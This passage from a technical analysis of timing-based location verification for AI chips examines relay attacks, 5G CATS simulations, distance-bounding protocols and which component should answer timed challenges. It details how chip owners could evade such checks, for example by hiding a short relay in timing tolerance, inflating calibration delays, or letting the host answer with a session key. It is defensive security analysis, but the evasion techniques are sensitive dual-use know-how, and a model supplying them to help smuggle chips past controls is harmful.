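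Puzzles might burden a VPN company with thousands of customers, but they have almost no effect on a helper that serves only one. Abdou acknowledged that a private helper would escape this defense, but argued that it would be impractical to own one everywhere a person might want to appear. That argument is reasonable for someone guessing passwords to accounts in many cities. A chip smuggler, however, needs to appear in only one building in one permitted country, and a server there costs very little compared with the chips.

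A chip's device key closes this gap, because a helper without the key has to forward the challenge to the real chip. But this advantage over CPV lasts only while the owner can't use the key on another machine.

Some websites look for a simpler sign of a proxy, a difference between the round-trip times of the basic internet connection (TCP) and the encryption handshake (TLS). Residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections, often set up the TCP connection themselves but pass the TLS handshake through to the real client. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) notes that the two times often differ enough to reveal the proxy. A helper that handled both steps itself would show no such difference.

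### Signed replies and real VPNs

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest successor to CPV. It is designed for blockchain networks, whose operators may earn more by claiming a false location. The paper cites CPV but returns to round trips and overlapping discs. The client and landmark both sign the timing messages. Because landmarks may also be dishonest, the system ignores a set share of the smallest distances in each direction. It reports an "uncertainty", the furthest the client could be from its claimed location.

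The researchers tested this on 450 machines in the United States. With 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was below 100 km for about 45% of honest machines and below 1,000 km for about 95%. With only 37 landmarks, those figures fell to about 25% and 85%. The researchers also falsely reported 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico as being in the mainland United States, and every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 km. A 1,000 km limit would therefore have rejected all the false locations and about 5% of honest machines. A 1,500 km limit would have rejected only 2% of honest machines but accepted a tenth of the false locations.

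The test machines could not run the researchers' program, so they answered ordinary unsigned pings. The figures therefore show how well the timing works, but they don't test the signed exchange. They also depend on a curve fitted to ordinary internet delays. When the researchers used the speed of light in fibre instead, the share of honest machines that came in under 1,000 km fell from 95% to 67%. Setting a limit that no private fibre line could beat would have reduced the share on this network by roughly that much.

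Sheng and colleagues tested real VPNs, though with only eight clients. Five in Europe connected through Virginia, and three in South America connected through Texas. The lowest uncertainty was about 5,000 km without the VPN and rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst cases with it. The system automatically classed two of the South American clients as dishonest because their delays exceeded the maximum set during calibration. The VPN made the false claims easier to catch, as the theory predicts. But these clients were on other continents and used ordinary VPN servers, so we can infer little from the result about a relay a few hundred kilometres long on a good private line. The signing keys also belonged to blockchain accounts, not to particular machines, so a client could have copied its key to the VPN server and had the server answer.

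In their chip proposal, O'Gara and colleagues also point to a 2022 method by Kohls and Diaz that searches for the most likely position given several delays. This method is useful for finding an honest machine, but it is open to the distortions that affect any best-guess estimate.

No published experiment appears to have put a working relay in front of an AI accelerator. Alpay and Alpay timed real accelerators, but the false locations they ruled out were only points on a map. Rajaraman and colleagues only simulated relays, modeling relays of many lengths as a fixed delay added to each message.

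## How long a relay can hide inside the permitted delay: the 5G CATS simulations

The verifier's tolerance for variation in honest reply times also leaves room for the delay a relay adds. Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University simulated relays of up to 2,500 km to find out how much room it leaves. Their design, 5G CATS, tries to make honest reply times so consistent that the verifier needs very little tolerance.

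### A radio inside the chip package

5G CATS replaces the route through the internet and the host, where delays vary, with a short radio link. The chip's package contains a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine that holds the keys, and an interlock, a circuit that can stop the chip from computing. Each approved site has a private 5G base station, run by a licensed carrier so that the chip's owner does not control it. The base station and the verifier's server together act as the landmark. The base station provides the known position, and the server, connected to it by fibre, sends the challenges and times the replies.

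The chip first proves its identity with its device key and agrees with the verifier on a temporary session key, which lets it authenticate later replies quickly. The server then sends challenges at random intervals. The chip encrypts each reply with the session key and includes its own identity, the identity of the base station it is using and a packet number that changes every round. The encryption takes about 10 microseconds, so it adds almost nothing to the round-trip time. The server accepts a round only if the encryption, packet number, base station and timing all pass.

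An owner could put an imitation base station next to a chip in a restricted country and have it broadcast an approved identity. To detect this, the verifier compares the chip's report with the carrier's record of where the chip is connected. The imitation station cannot create that record, so the owner would have to forward the traffic by fibre to the real base station. The imitation would then be an ordinary relay, which the verifier has to detect using the time limit. Rajaraman and colleagues specified this comparison but did not simulate it.

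The design assumes that the owner cannot tamper with the package but may control everything around it, including the host, the power supply and the fibre between the base station and the server. Keeping the radio and the keys in one package leaves no link between them that the owner could lengthen. The researchers argue that existing packaging methods could combine these parts, but they have not built such a chip.

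### From uneven replies to hideable distance

A relay of length d makes the signal travel d further in each direction, which adds 2d ÷ fibre speed to the round-trip time. In the owner's best case, the chip replies as fast as an honest chip ever does. The relay then passes if

fastest honest reply + 2d ÷ fibre speed ≤ time limit

Solving for the largest d gives the hideable distance, the length of relay whose added delay fits inside the tolerance:

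hideable distance = ½ × fibre speed × (time limit − fastest honest reply)

This is where the figure of 100 km of relay per millisecond of tolerance comes from.

To measure the tolerance, Rajaraman and colleagues simulated two kinds of 5G cell. One used the ordinary broadband service that most public networks run. The other used settings for ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), a 5G service for uses such as remote surgery and industrial control. For each kind, they ran 20 variations with 1,000 rounds each and set the time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies passed.

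| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Tolerance | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated hideable distance | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Every relayed round fails from | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The 3,928 km is probably too pessimistic, because it depends on the two fastest replies out of 20,000. Measuring the tolerance from the reply time that only 1% of honest rounds beat reduces it to 29.15 ms on default 5G, or about 2,900 km of relay. The 5G CATS tolerance barely changes, to 2.51 ms. The researchers call the hideable distance an estimate, not a security guarantee, because a longer run could produce a faster or slower reply. The estimate also assumes a fibre relay, and a link at the speed of light in a vacuum would increase the 260 km for 5G CATS to 390 km.

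In the simulation, the chip was 300 m from the base station, but its fastest reply took 3.11 ms, almost all of it due to radio scheduling. That time alone shows only that the chip was within 311 km. 5G CATS gets a tighter limit by treating the scheduling delay as known and checking for any additional delay. This works only if the owner cannot shorten the scheduling delay, whereas a distance bound holds whatever the owner does to the equipment.

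### How a waiting slot absorbs the relay's delay

Ordinary 5G does so badly because the chip has to wait for its turn to transmit. The base station and its devices share frequencies and take turns, and in the default cell the chip's turn comes once every 10 ms. The chip must also use one turn to ask permission to send data, wait for the answer, and send its reply in a later turn. Sending the reply took 35.92 ms of the 40.25 ms median.

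Suppose an honest reply is ready 6 ms before the next turn. A 500 km relay would delay it by 5 ms, but it would still leave on the same turn, so the verifier would see no difference. A 700 km relay would delay it by 7 ms, so it would miss that turn by 1 ms and leave 10 ms later, on the following one.

Both effects appear in the simulation. The table compares the relay's delay in fibre with the change in the typical round trip and the share of rounds over the limit.

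| Relay length | Delay in fibre | Default 5G median | Default 5G rounds rejected | 5G CATS median | 5G CATS rounds rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 ms | 40.3 ms | 0.1% | 3.9 ms | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 2.5 ms | 40.3 ms | 0.1% | 6.4 ms | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 5 ms | 41.0 ms | 0.1% | 8.9 ms | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 45.9 ms | 0.4% | 13.9 ms | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 20 ms | 62.0 ms | 100% | 23.9 ms | 100% |

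On default 5G, a 1,000 km relay adds 10 ms of fibre delay but raises the median by only 5.6 ms, and 99.6% of its replies pass. A 2,000 km relay raises the median by nearly 22 ms, slightly more than the fibre delay. Under 5G CATS the chip can send every 1.25 ms, so its replies spend much less time waiting, and that wait can hide less of the relay's delay. The median therefore rises almost exactly in proportion to the relay's length.

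How far away a relay can hide therefore depends more on the length of a transmission slot, which the carrier chooses, than on the distance to the verifier's server. With 1 ms slots, the estimated hideable distance is 973 km even with the other 5G CATS settings. It falls to 499 km with 0.5 ms slots and to 260 km with the 0.25 ms slots used in the main simulation. Slots of 0.125 ms reduce it to 165 km, but they need radio frequencies with a shorter range, so the simulated chip was 100 m from the base station instead of 300 m. Putting 1,000 km of fibre between the base station and the server raises the time limit from 5.72 ms to 15.95 ms but leaves the tolerance at 2.62 ms. Every reply takes about 10 ms longer, and the verifier can add that delay to the limit if it knows how long the delay is.

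Rajaraman and colleagues say their results do not bound a real URLLC cell's performance in either direction. A real cell might do better if it reserved transmission turns in advance, which the simulator could not do. This would remove the need to ask permission, which took 2.27 ms of a 3.65 ms median in a 20-round trace. But a real cell might also do worse, because the simulation gave the chip perfect radio conditions, a clear line of sight and a cell with no other devices, while a real base station might have to serve thousands of chips. IAPS doubts that satellite positioning would work reliably in data centres because of radio interference and metal, and an indoor 5G link could face some of the same problems. So far, carriers have mostly deployed URLLC in private industrial networks and a few pilots.

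### Relays that fail only some rounds

In the 5G CATS simulations, a 300 km relay fails every round, a 250 km relay fails 99% of rounds, a 150 km relay 27%, and a 50 km relay 1%. The 150 km relay adds 1.5 ms, which raises the median reply time to about 5.4 ms, just under the 5.72 ms limit. Most replies therefore pass, and the relay is detectable only from the slower ones.

An honest chip fails one round in a thousand, so the verifier cannot treat a single failure as proof of a relay. 5G CATS counts failures over the last 1,000 rounds and flags a chip once there are nine. If an honest chip's failures are independent, the chance of nine or more in that window is about one in a million.

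When Rajaraman and colleagues replayed the simulated rounds, this test flagged none of the 20 honest chips. It flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 rounds, and all 20 behind a 300 km relay within nine rounds. At 50 km it flagged only 14 of 20. Those chips failed 0.95% of rounds, or 9.5 per thousand, so some had not yet reached nine failures when the simulation ended. A longer simulation would have caught more of them.

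The verifier decides how long 374 rounds take. At one round a minute, they take a little over six hours, but at one an hour, they take more than two weeks, during which the chip could be working almost normally.

The false-alarm rate is harder to judge. With a million chips, a one-in-a-million chance per 1,000 rounds means an average of at least one false flag every 1,000 rounds, or more than one a day if each chip has a round every minute. That seems manageable if a flag leads to a phone call or a closer look at the data. A bigger problem is that real failures may not be independent. A busy cell or a faulty router could slow every chip at a site at once and produce hundreds of false flags. The researchers saw no sign of failures clustering, but the simulated cell had no other traffic to cause it. They also set the time limits using the same rounds on which they then tested the rule, which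 guaranteed an honest failure rate of 0.1%. They acknowledge that 20 runs are too few to establish the false-alarm rate in use.

### Using the median or the fastest reply

The rejection rate doesn't reflect added delay that stays within the limit, but the median can. On default 5G, a 1,000 km relay raises the rejection rate only from 0.1% to 0.4%, but it raises the median from 40.3 ms to 45.9 ms, which would be hard to miss for a verifier who knew the normal value. A 250 km relay doesn't show up in the median either. The mean might reveal it, since replies that just miss their turn to transmit wait several extra milliseconds, but the paper reports only medians.

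Under 5G CATS the median is far more sensitive. A 50 km relay raises it by about 0.5 ms. If honest replies were spread evenly across the 2.6 ms tolerance, the median of 1,000 replies would typically vary by only about 0.04 ms between batches, so a 0.5 ms rise would stand out. With only 20 replies per batch, it would vary by nearer 0.3 ms, about as much as a 30 km relay adds.

The verifier could also judge a chip by the fastest of many replies, as Alpay and Alpay did for real rented GPUs, but this test needs a lower time limit because a relay has to pass only once. Under the ordinary 5.72 ms limit, a 250 km relay passes 1.2% of rounds, so it has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in 100 rounds.

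The same method becomes very strict when the limit is just above the fastest honest reply. The published figures imply that about 1% of honest 5G CATS replies arrive within 3.21 ms, and the fastest took 3.11 ms. If the verifier requires at least one reply within 3.21 ms in every 1,000 rounds, and rounds are independent, an honest chip has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing. The 3.21 ms limit leaves a tolerance of 0.1 ms, which would hide about 10 km of relay. On default 5G, the same approach would leave a tolerance of about 10 ms because very fast replies are so rare.

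That 10 km figure is calculated from simulated replies pooled across 20 cells. Real equipment could easily drift by more than 0.1 ms, and a software update or a change of cable route would also shift every reply. Still, the calculation suggests that repeated measurement can help at least as much as faster radio. But repeated measurement can't give an immediate answer, which matters if the result decides whether the chip may keep running.

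### What one missed reply should cost

5G CATS builds on PowerCATS, which an overlapping team published earlier in 2026. PowerCATS sends its challenges over the power line and has an interlock on the chip. If the chip fails a check, the interlock overwrites a key needed to decrypt the start-up code, so the chip can never start again.

This rule is a strong deterrent, but it also disables honest chips, which sometimes miss the time limit. An honest chip that misses an average of one round in a thousand has a 63% chance of missing at least once in 1,000 rounds. At one round a minute, about half of such chips would be disabled within 12 hours. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the rule to their simulated honest chips, it disabled 11 of 20 under 5G CATS and 9 of 20 on default 5G. A looser limit would disable honest chips more slowly, but it would also let an attacker hide a longer relay.

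5G CATS replaces the permanent penalty with short leases. After each successful round, the verifier sends a signed lease that lets the chip compute until a set time. If the lease runs out, the interlock stops the chip until the next successful round. The chip keeps its keys throughout. An owner gains nothing by cutting the radio link, because the chip stops without new leases. In the replay, no honest owner's chip stopped for more than one round.

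Leases also make a long relay useless, even if no one proves that it exists. A chip behind a 250 km relay would receive a lease in only about one round in 80. But a 150 km relay passes 73% of rounds, and a 50 km relay passes 99%, so leases alone would hardly inconvenience the owner. Longer leases would help such an owner further. If each lease lasted for five rounds and failures were independent, a chip behind a 150 km relay would rarely run out, since it would have to fail five times in a row. Catching these shorter relays requires counting failed rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues let whoever runs the system decide how long a lease lasts and what happens to a chip caught this way.

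The two designs are harder to compare on timing. PowerCATS calculates delays from a formula and doesn't simulate a spread of replies, so it gives no tolerance from which to work out how much distance a relay could hide. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how far the verifier's server could be from the chip and still distinguish the chip's reply from that of an attacker 3,000 km away. They assumed the attacker had a perfect link at the speed of light in a vacuum, so its reply would take 20 ms.

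An honest PowerCATS reply takes between 10.6 and 14.2 ms even when the server is next to the chip, and reaches 20 ms when the server is between 291 and 619 km away, depending on the settings. The slowest accepted 5G CATS reply starts at 5.72 ms and reaches 20 ms at 1,410 km. The comparison probably makes PowerCATS look better than it is, because its formula assumes that messages never queue and that the error rate on the power line is constant. Real power lines are noisy, and their electrical properties change as appliances switch on and off. Both designs have similar security assumptions, however, and neither figure is much use for judging a relay just across a border.

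### An owner who slows the calibration

All of these tests compare a chip's replies with normal ones, so the verifier must first learn what replies are normal at each site. Rajaraman and colleagues describe doing this without interference from the chip's owner as an open problem.

Suppose the owner adds 1 ms to every reply while the verifier calibrates the system. The time limit, the median and the fastest reply are then all 1 ms too high. The owner can later remove the added delay and move the chip behind a 100 km relay, which adds the same 1 ms. Reply times stay the same, so repeated testing doesn't reveal the change. The fibre behind the base station creates the same risk, because the design allows for the owner controlling it. If the verifier adds 10 ms to the limit for a long cable route and someone later shortens the route, up to 1,000 km of relay could fit in the time saved.

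Honest devices may also add delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security hardware on AI chips, suggests that a device could slow its replies for privacy, until they only just confirm that it is in the expected region. A verifier can allow this if it relies on distance bounds, but not if it relies on the chip's usual reply time, because the added delay could later hide a relay.

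The obvious remedy is to calibrate with a device that the verifier owns and installs at the site, which the chip's owner would have less opportunity to slow down. The verifier could also compare sites with identical equipment. If the fastest reply at one site is a millisecond slower than at the others, the verifier should find out why before accepting it as normal. Neither approach has a published test. A landmark at every site would also be open to physical attack. IAPS notes that an adversary who can reach a landmark has more ways to attack it than one who can only send it messages.

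### Gdańsk and Kaliningrad

IAPS gives the example of a Russian company that runs a chip in Kaliningrad while claiming it is in Gdańsk. The distance rule allows 1 ms in Gdańsk, but even the fastest 5G CATS reply takes more than three times that long, so every chip that really is there would fail the rule. 5G CATS can help here only by checking for unusual delay.

A straight 100 km relay adds 1 ms, well within the 2.60 ms tolerance. It took a median of 374 rounds to reach nine failures, which implies that it fails 2% to 3% of rounds, so the chip in Kaliningrad would almost certainly pass any single check and receive its lease. A real cable would be somewhat longer. IAPS's estimate of the cost of leasing a fibre between the two cities implies a route of about 125 km, which would add 1.25 ms. This would cause more failures, but most rounds would still pass.

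If the simulated figures held in Gdańsk, a verifier that repeated the test every minute would typically flag the chip within a working day. Testing the median or the fastest reply could flag it sooner. But on default 5G the relay would go unnoticed, since even a relay two and a half times as long changed neither the rejection rate nor the median.

None of the simulated radio settings would catch a 100 km relay in every round, because even the shortest slots leave enough time for a relay of an estimated 165 km. Reserving transmission turns might reduce that distance, but nobody has measured by how much. At about 600 km, which IAPS gives as the distance between Qingdao in China and Seoul, 5G CATS would reject every relayed reply, while default 5G would accept nearly all of them.

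The weak point in Gdańsk is the calibration, because an owner who could inflate the normal reply time by one millisecond would hide the relay's entire delay. A site visit could establish where the chip is without relying on timing. A cost-benefit analysis summarised on CSET's *export controls* page recommends combining ping-based checks with a few physical inspections, and sites this close to a restricted border are sensible places for them. An inspector would need to confirm that the registered chip itself is in the building, since a radio and a fibre connection there would be enough to run the relay.

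## When the host computer answers for the chip

A chip communicates with the landmark only through its host computer, which passes each challenge to the chip through a driver, the software that operates the chip. Similarly, in Intel's tool for checking Nvidia GPUs, a program on the host collects evidence from the driver and sends it to Intel for verification. The chip's owner usually controls the host. If the host produces an acceptable reply by itself, the landmark has timed the host, and the chip may be somewhere else.

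According to IAPS, nearly all delay-based methods combine a distance measurement with a cryptographic proof that the replies come from the real device. In *Secure Verification of Location Claims with Simultaneous Distance Modification*, Shmatikov and Wang write that verifiers must be able to link a signal to the device that emitted it, and that every published method of locating wireless devices assumes they can. For an AI chip, this assumption holds only if the key used to answer the timed challenge is inside the accelerator.

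### A fast reply that needs a secret

Cryptographers have studied this problem for more than 30 years, mostly for smart cards and door keys. A distance-bounding protocol is an exchange of messages that proves the holder of a particular secret is within a certain distance. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, Brands and Chaum (1994) split the exchange into a slow part and a fast part.

During the slow set-up, the device picks a string of random bits and sends the verifier a commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them. In the fast phase, the verifier sends one random challenge bit at a time and times each reply. The device compares the challenge bit with its next secret bit and immediately answers 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. In a final, untimed step, the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange. The verifier then checks that the commitment, the revealed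 bits, the replies and the signed record all agree.

Each reply depends on both a challenge and a secret bit, so a distant device can't reply before the challenge arrives, and a nearby impostor has to guess the bit. The impostor has a 50% chance of guessing each bit, so its chance of getting 20 bits right is about one in a million. The signature is slow, but it doesn't add to the measured time.

Hancke and Kuhn removed the final signature in 2005. In their version, the device and the verifier already share a key, which they combine with fresh random numbers to compute two rows of bits. The device answers a challenge of 0 with the next bit of one row and a challenge of 1 with the next bit of the other. An impostor can question the real device in advance with guessed challenges. It then knows the right answer half the time and can guess otherwise, so it gets 75% of bits right on average. This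 version therefore needs about 48 bits to reduce the impostor's chances to one in a million.

In the lecture slides *Distance-bounding protocols*, Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues recommend exchanging single bits because the time needed to transmit a longer message can hide a relay. This matters when the verifier wants to know whether a card is within a few metres. Sending a 100-byte message over a 10 gigabit per second link takes only 0.08 microseconds, enough time for a signal to travel through 8 m of fibre and back. A landmark checking which country a chip is in can therefore send the whole challenge in one packet, as long as the timed reply requires a secret.

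### Mafia fraud and terrorist fraud

In mafia fraud, an attacker relays messages between an honest verifier and an honest device that is far away. Drimer and Murdoch demonstrated it with bank cards. A diner puts a card into a waiter's doctored terminal to pay $20 for a meal. The terminal is secretly linked to a fake card held by an accomplice in a jewellery shop. The fake card passes the shop's messages to the diner's real card, which answers them, and the diner pays for a $2,000 ring. The equipment cost less than $500 and worked on the live British payment system, whose terminals tolerated delays of many seconds.

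The relay in Tokyo for a chip in Shanghai is also mafia fraud. The diner is a victim and the chip's owner is the attacker, but for the protocol it matters only whether the device itself is honest. A chip that keeps its secrets and replies only when it receives a challenge is in the same position as the diner's card, so timing can expose the relay.

In terrorist fraud, the device's owner helps an accomplice near the verifier without handing over the long-term key. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the owner could give the accomplice the secret bits for one session. The accomplice would answer every challenge on time, and the distant device would sign the record afterwards. The verifier would receive correct replies and a genuine signature.

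Bussard and Bagga observed in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2004) that Brands and Chaum had left this problem open, and extended the protocol to address it. A common remedy is to choose the session's secrets so that anyone who has all of them can calculate the long-term key. This may deter a cardholder who would help an accomplice once but would not give away the card for good. Such protocols are hard to prove secure. Boureanu and Vaudenay reviewed the field in *Optimal Proximity Proofs* and found only two protocols with formal guarantees against mafia fraud, terrorist fraud and distance fraud (a dishonest device pretending, without help, to be closer than it is).

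This remedy would not help with AI chips, and it could make things worse. The same owner controls the chip in Shanghai and the host in Tokyo, so it has no reason to withhold a key from the host. The owner also doesn't have the device key, which is inside the chip. If the chip gave the host enough information to answer under such a protocol, the host could calculate the device key and impersonate the chip indefinitely. The chip has to keep both its temporary secrets and its permanent key from the host, so that the owner can only relay messages, which takes time.

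### Three ways to answer the challenge

The accelerator could sign every challenge with its device key. The timed path then runs from the landmark through the host to the accelerator and back. If the host stays in Tokyo while the chip moves to Shanghai, the host becomes an ordinary relay and adds at least 17.6 ms. The main disadvantage is that signing takes time, and the time may vary.

Using the device key only once would be faster. The accelerator proves its identity during set-up, and the host receives a session key for answering the timed challenges, so the timed path ends at the host. The Shanghai chip takes part in the untimed set-up, and the Tokyo host then replies to Osaka in about 9.33 ms, as it would if the chip were beside it. The host's location is measured correctly but is wrongly recorded as the chip's.

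To expose this, the verifier would have to time a step that only the accelerator can perform. A tighter time limit or a closer landmark would not help, because the replies do come from Tokyo. Requiring a new session key every hour would not help either, since the host could contact Shanghai again each time.

A designer could introduce this weakness by accident. In a TLS handshake, a device proves its identity with its long-term key. The program that set up the connection then uses temporary keys, and if that program runs on the host's processor, the host has those keys. In the design document *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the chip authenticates itself over TLS, and then landmarks measure its delay with repeated pings. The document's rule that the host may relay only signed messages prevents the attack if it covers every ping reply, because the chip must then answer each ping. If the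 rule covers only the initial authentication, the host can answer the pings. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an encrypted connection followed by a challenge, but don't specify which component holds the connection's keys.

In the third option, which 5G CATS uses, the accelerator keeps the session key inside the chip and answers each challenge itself. In an ordinary server, the host still carries the messages, but it cannot produce a valid reply. The timed path therefore ends in the accelerator, and encryption in 5G CATS adds only as much delay as a relay over 1 km of fibre would.

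| What produces the timed reply | Where the timed path ends | Effect of moving the chip to Shanghai and leaving the host in Tokyo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator, with its device key | Accelerator | Adds at least 17.6 ms |
| Host, with a session key | Host | Adds no delay |
| Accelerator, with a session key | Accelerator | Adds at least 17.6 ms |

The H100 already uses a session key, but that key would not suit a landmark. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, explains that the verifier checks the GPU and then agrees on a shared key with it. The key protects data passing between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment on the host. Both sides can create valid messages with this key, so a landmark could not tell whether a reply made with it came from the GPU or the host. The landmark would need a separate key that only it and the GPU held.

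Even then, the landmark could forge replies, because it would hold the key too. A verifier worried about compromised landmarks could have the chip then sign a record of the exchange with its device key, as Brands and Chaum proposed. The signature would prove that the chip took part, but not how quickly it answered.

### What slow signing costs

If the accelerator signs every challenge, the signing time becomes part of the round trip. The verifier can leave it in and accept a larger disc of possible locations, or try to subtract it.

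Leaving the signing time in the measured delay is safe but can cause honest chips to fail. The honest reply from Tokyo met Osaka's 9.6 ms limit with only about 0.27 ms to spare, and that was measured with ordinary pings, which involve no signing. A chip in Tokyo that took 1 ms to sign would typically fail. A landmark in Tokyo could allow much more time for signing. To rule out China even for signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply must arrive within about 7 ms, so if the network takes 2 ms, the chip has 5 ms to sign.

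Alpay and Alpay also used network probes to the server to measure the 0.79 ms delay for a rented B200. If the landmark had waited another millisecond for the GPU to sign, the radius would have grown from 79 km to 179 km.

If the verifier instead subtracts a signing time s from the round-trip time T, the radius becomes

r = ½ × (T − s) × signal speed

This gives a smaller disc, but the disc is reliable only if the chip can't sign faster than s. If the verifier subtracts 10 ms and the owner finds a way to sign in 9 ms, the owner gains 1 ms, which is enough for a 100 km relay in fibre. If honest signing times vary by 1 ms and the verifier accepts the slowest, that variation can hide a relay of the same length.

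Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply removes most of the random variation, but it doesn't help if the owner can make every signature faster. Tee and Happel raise this problem for their GPU fingerprint, a calculation whose result identifies an individual chip. The owner might optimise the calculation or run the chip at a higher clock speed, then use the time saved to offset the delay from moving the chip further away. The calculation takes about 2.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200, so making it 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough for 2,900 km of relay. A timed challenge should therefore involve as little work as possible.

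Kuhn and colleagues give a similar example for smart cards. A cryptographic calculation of 10,000 clock cycles takes 1 ms on a 10 MHz chip. If the chip keeps time with a cheap internal circuit that is accurate only to about 10%, the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 0.1 ms, which is the time light in a vacuum takes to travel 15 km and back. A basic crystal would reduce the error to about 15 m.

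The host's software can cause a larger problem. Kuhn and colleagues warn that if a secure module only computes the cryptographic answer and ordinary equipment handles the packets, an attacker can replace that equipment with something faster. They timed exchanges between a contactless card and a Linux computer at about 14.67 ms, although the card and reader needed only about 3 ms to exchange the messages by radio. The computer's software and its connection to the reader took the rest. A chip's owner controls the host and can speed it up, whereas a customer can't speed up a shop's card reader. If a verifier allowed 11 ms for delays in the host, an owner with a faster host could use that time to relay messages over 1,100 km.

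No one appears to have published measurements of how long an H100 takes to sign a fresh challenge, or how much that time varies, so it is unknown how much of this applies to the H100. A complete software check of a GPU can take around 30 seconds, but that includes gathering and examining evidence about the chip, so it is a poor guide to the signing time. A useful benchmark would measure signing times on idle and busy GPUs, at different clock speeds and with different hosts. The fastest result would matter most, because it limits how much an owner could gain if the verifier subtracted a typical signing time.

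Some contactless cards avoid the problem by signing after the timed exchange. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general form of this method, in which the card prepares a random number in advance, sends it as soon as the challenge arrives, and later uses its key to authenticate both the challenge and its random number. A nearby impostor would have to guess the card's number. If the impostor sent the card an invented challenge to get the number early, the attack would fail because the card would then authenticate the wrong challenge.

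MIFARE Plus and DESFire cards, used for access control among other things, have a timed check of this kind. The card that Kuhn and colleagues tested had a stated reply limit of 1.7 ms and took about 1.6 ms. They put the slack at 0.1 to 0.2 ms, or about 15 km of distance. Mastercard's version, published in 2016, also has the terminal and card exchange random numbers. The card reports its expected response times and includes them in data that it signs later. If the reply is late, the terminal can try twice more, in case something interrupted the card.

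An AI chip could use the same approach, but it would have to generate the random reply itself and withhold it from the host until the challenge arrived. If the chip gave the host a list of replies in advance, the host could answer from Tokyo, as an accomplice does in terrorist fraud.

### What the H100 prototype establishes

Supporters of location checks often point out that the method already works on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has successfully prototyped a "rudimentary version". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers on Google Cloud Run as landmarks. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, refers to more than one working prototype.

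None of these accounts gives enough detail to judge whether an owner could move the chip and leave the host behind. They don't identify the timed message, the component that answered it or the data that the H100 signed, and they don't mention a test with a relay. The prototype is evidence that an H100 and a set of rented servers can carry out some form of the check, but not that the check is secure.

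The demonstration used Google Cloud Run, which runs programs that respond to web requests. It therefore probably timed messages over a web connection, with software on the host handling the H100's end. That is compatible with all three arrangements in the table, since the host might have requested a signature from the GPU every time or only once.

The H100 does have a suitable key. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says that Nvidia's public documents place the secret key on the chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that the H100 has a private key, but that it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it. If nobody can copy the key, a prototype could have the GPU sign every challenge using features it already has. Nvidia built the firmware, driver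 software and verification procedures this requires for confidential computing, which protects customers' data while the GPU is processing it. But a customer checking a GPU before sending it data has little reason to care whether the signature takes 1 ms or 50 ms.

Having the GPU answer with its own session key would probably require new firmware. Avellar and Grunewald's plan includes an update that stores each chip's secret securely, gives it a limited connection to the rest of the chip, and adds on-chip software to communicate with landmarks. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, doesn't think this would be much work for Nvidia.

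CAIS Action Fund describes a slightly different approach, in which software under the chip owner's control could locate a chip to within about 50 miles. This software can safely carry messages between the landmark and the GPU, but it cannot safely hold the key used to answer them, because the owner could run the same software on a host in another country. The accuracy is also demanding, since a radius of 50 miles (80 km) corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 ms in fibre. Alpay and Alpay's fastest reply from the B200 server would just meet this, with 0.01 ms left for the GPU to sign. The verifier would need a closer landmark, or a signing time stable enough to subtract.

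Testers could find out whether the host or the GPU answers by adding a known delay, such as 20 ms, between them. If the GPU answers every challenge, the round trip measured at the landmark should grow by the total delay added in both directions. If the round trip doesn't change, the host is answering. Publishing this result for the H100 would be more informative than another demonstration with an honest owner.

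### Putting the processor next to the accelerator

Some newer products, such as Nvidia's Grace Hopper module, combine a general-purpose processor and an accelerator. The design document suggests that this improves security by limiting the distance between the two, so an owner can't easily leave the processor in Tokyo and send only the accelerator to Shanghai.

But a session key is just data, so it can be sent on from the processor that received it. If the processor runs the owner's software, the owner could take the whole module to Shanghai, complete the set-up there and send the session key to an ordinary computer in Tokyo, which could then answer every timed challenge. Combining the parts in one module prevents this only if the processor keeps the session key in protected hardware that the owner's programs can't read. The landmark also needs proof that the key belongs to the processor on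 that module.

5G CATS avoids this problem by using a single package, but existing chips would need another solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers installing a separate security device alongside the accelerator, which could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Such a device could hold the session key and answer quickly.

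The timed path would then end at the security device. If the owner could detach it, leave it in Tokyo and still use the accelerator in Shanghai, the landmark would be timing the device and not the accelerator, which is the same problem as with an ordinary host. The device would have to stop the accelerator from working without it, or make any attempt to separate them obvious to an inspector. Fitting devices to chips already in use would also require finding those chips, and owners with something to hide would be the least likely to report theirs.

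## When identity and location are proved by different machines

A server can answer pings for a distant chip when nothing binds the proof of the chip's identity to the measurement of its location. Security researchers were working on this problem in ordinary PCs well over a decade before anyone proposed locating AI chips by timing their replies.

### The cuckoo attack

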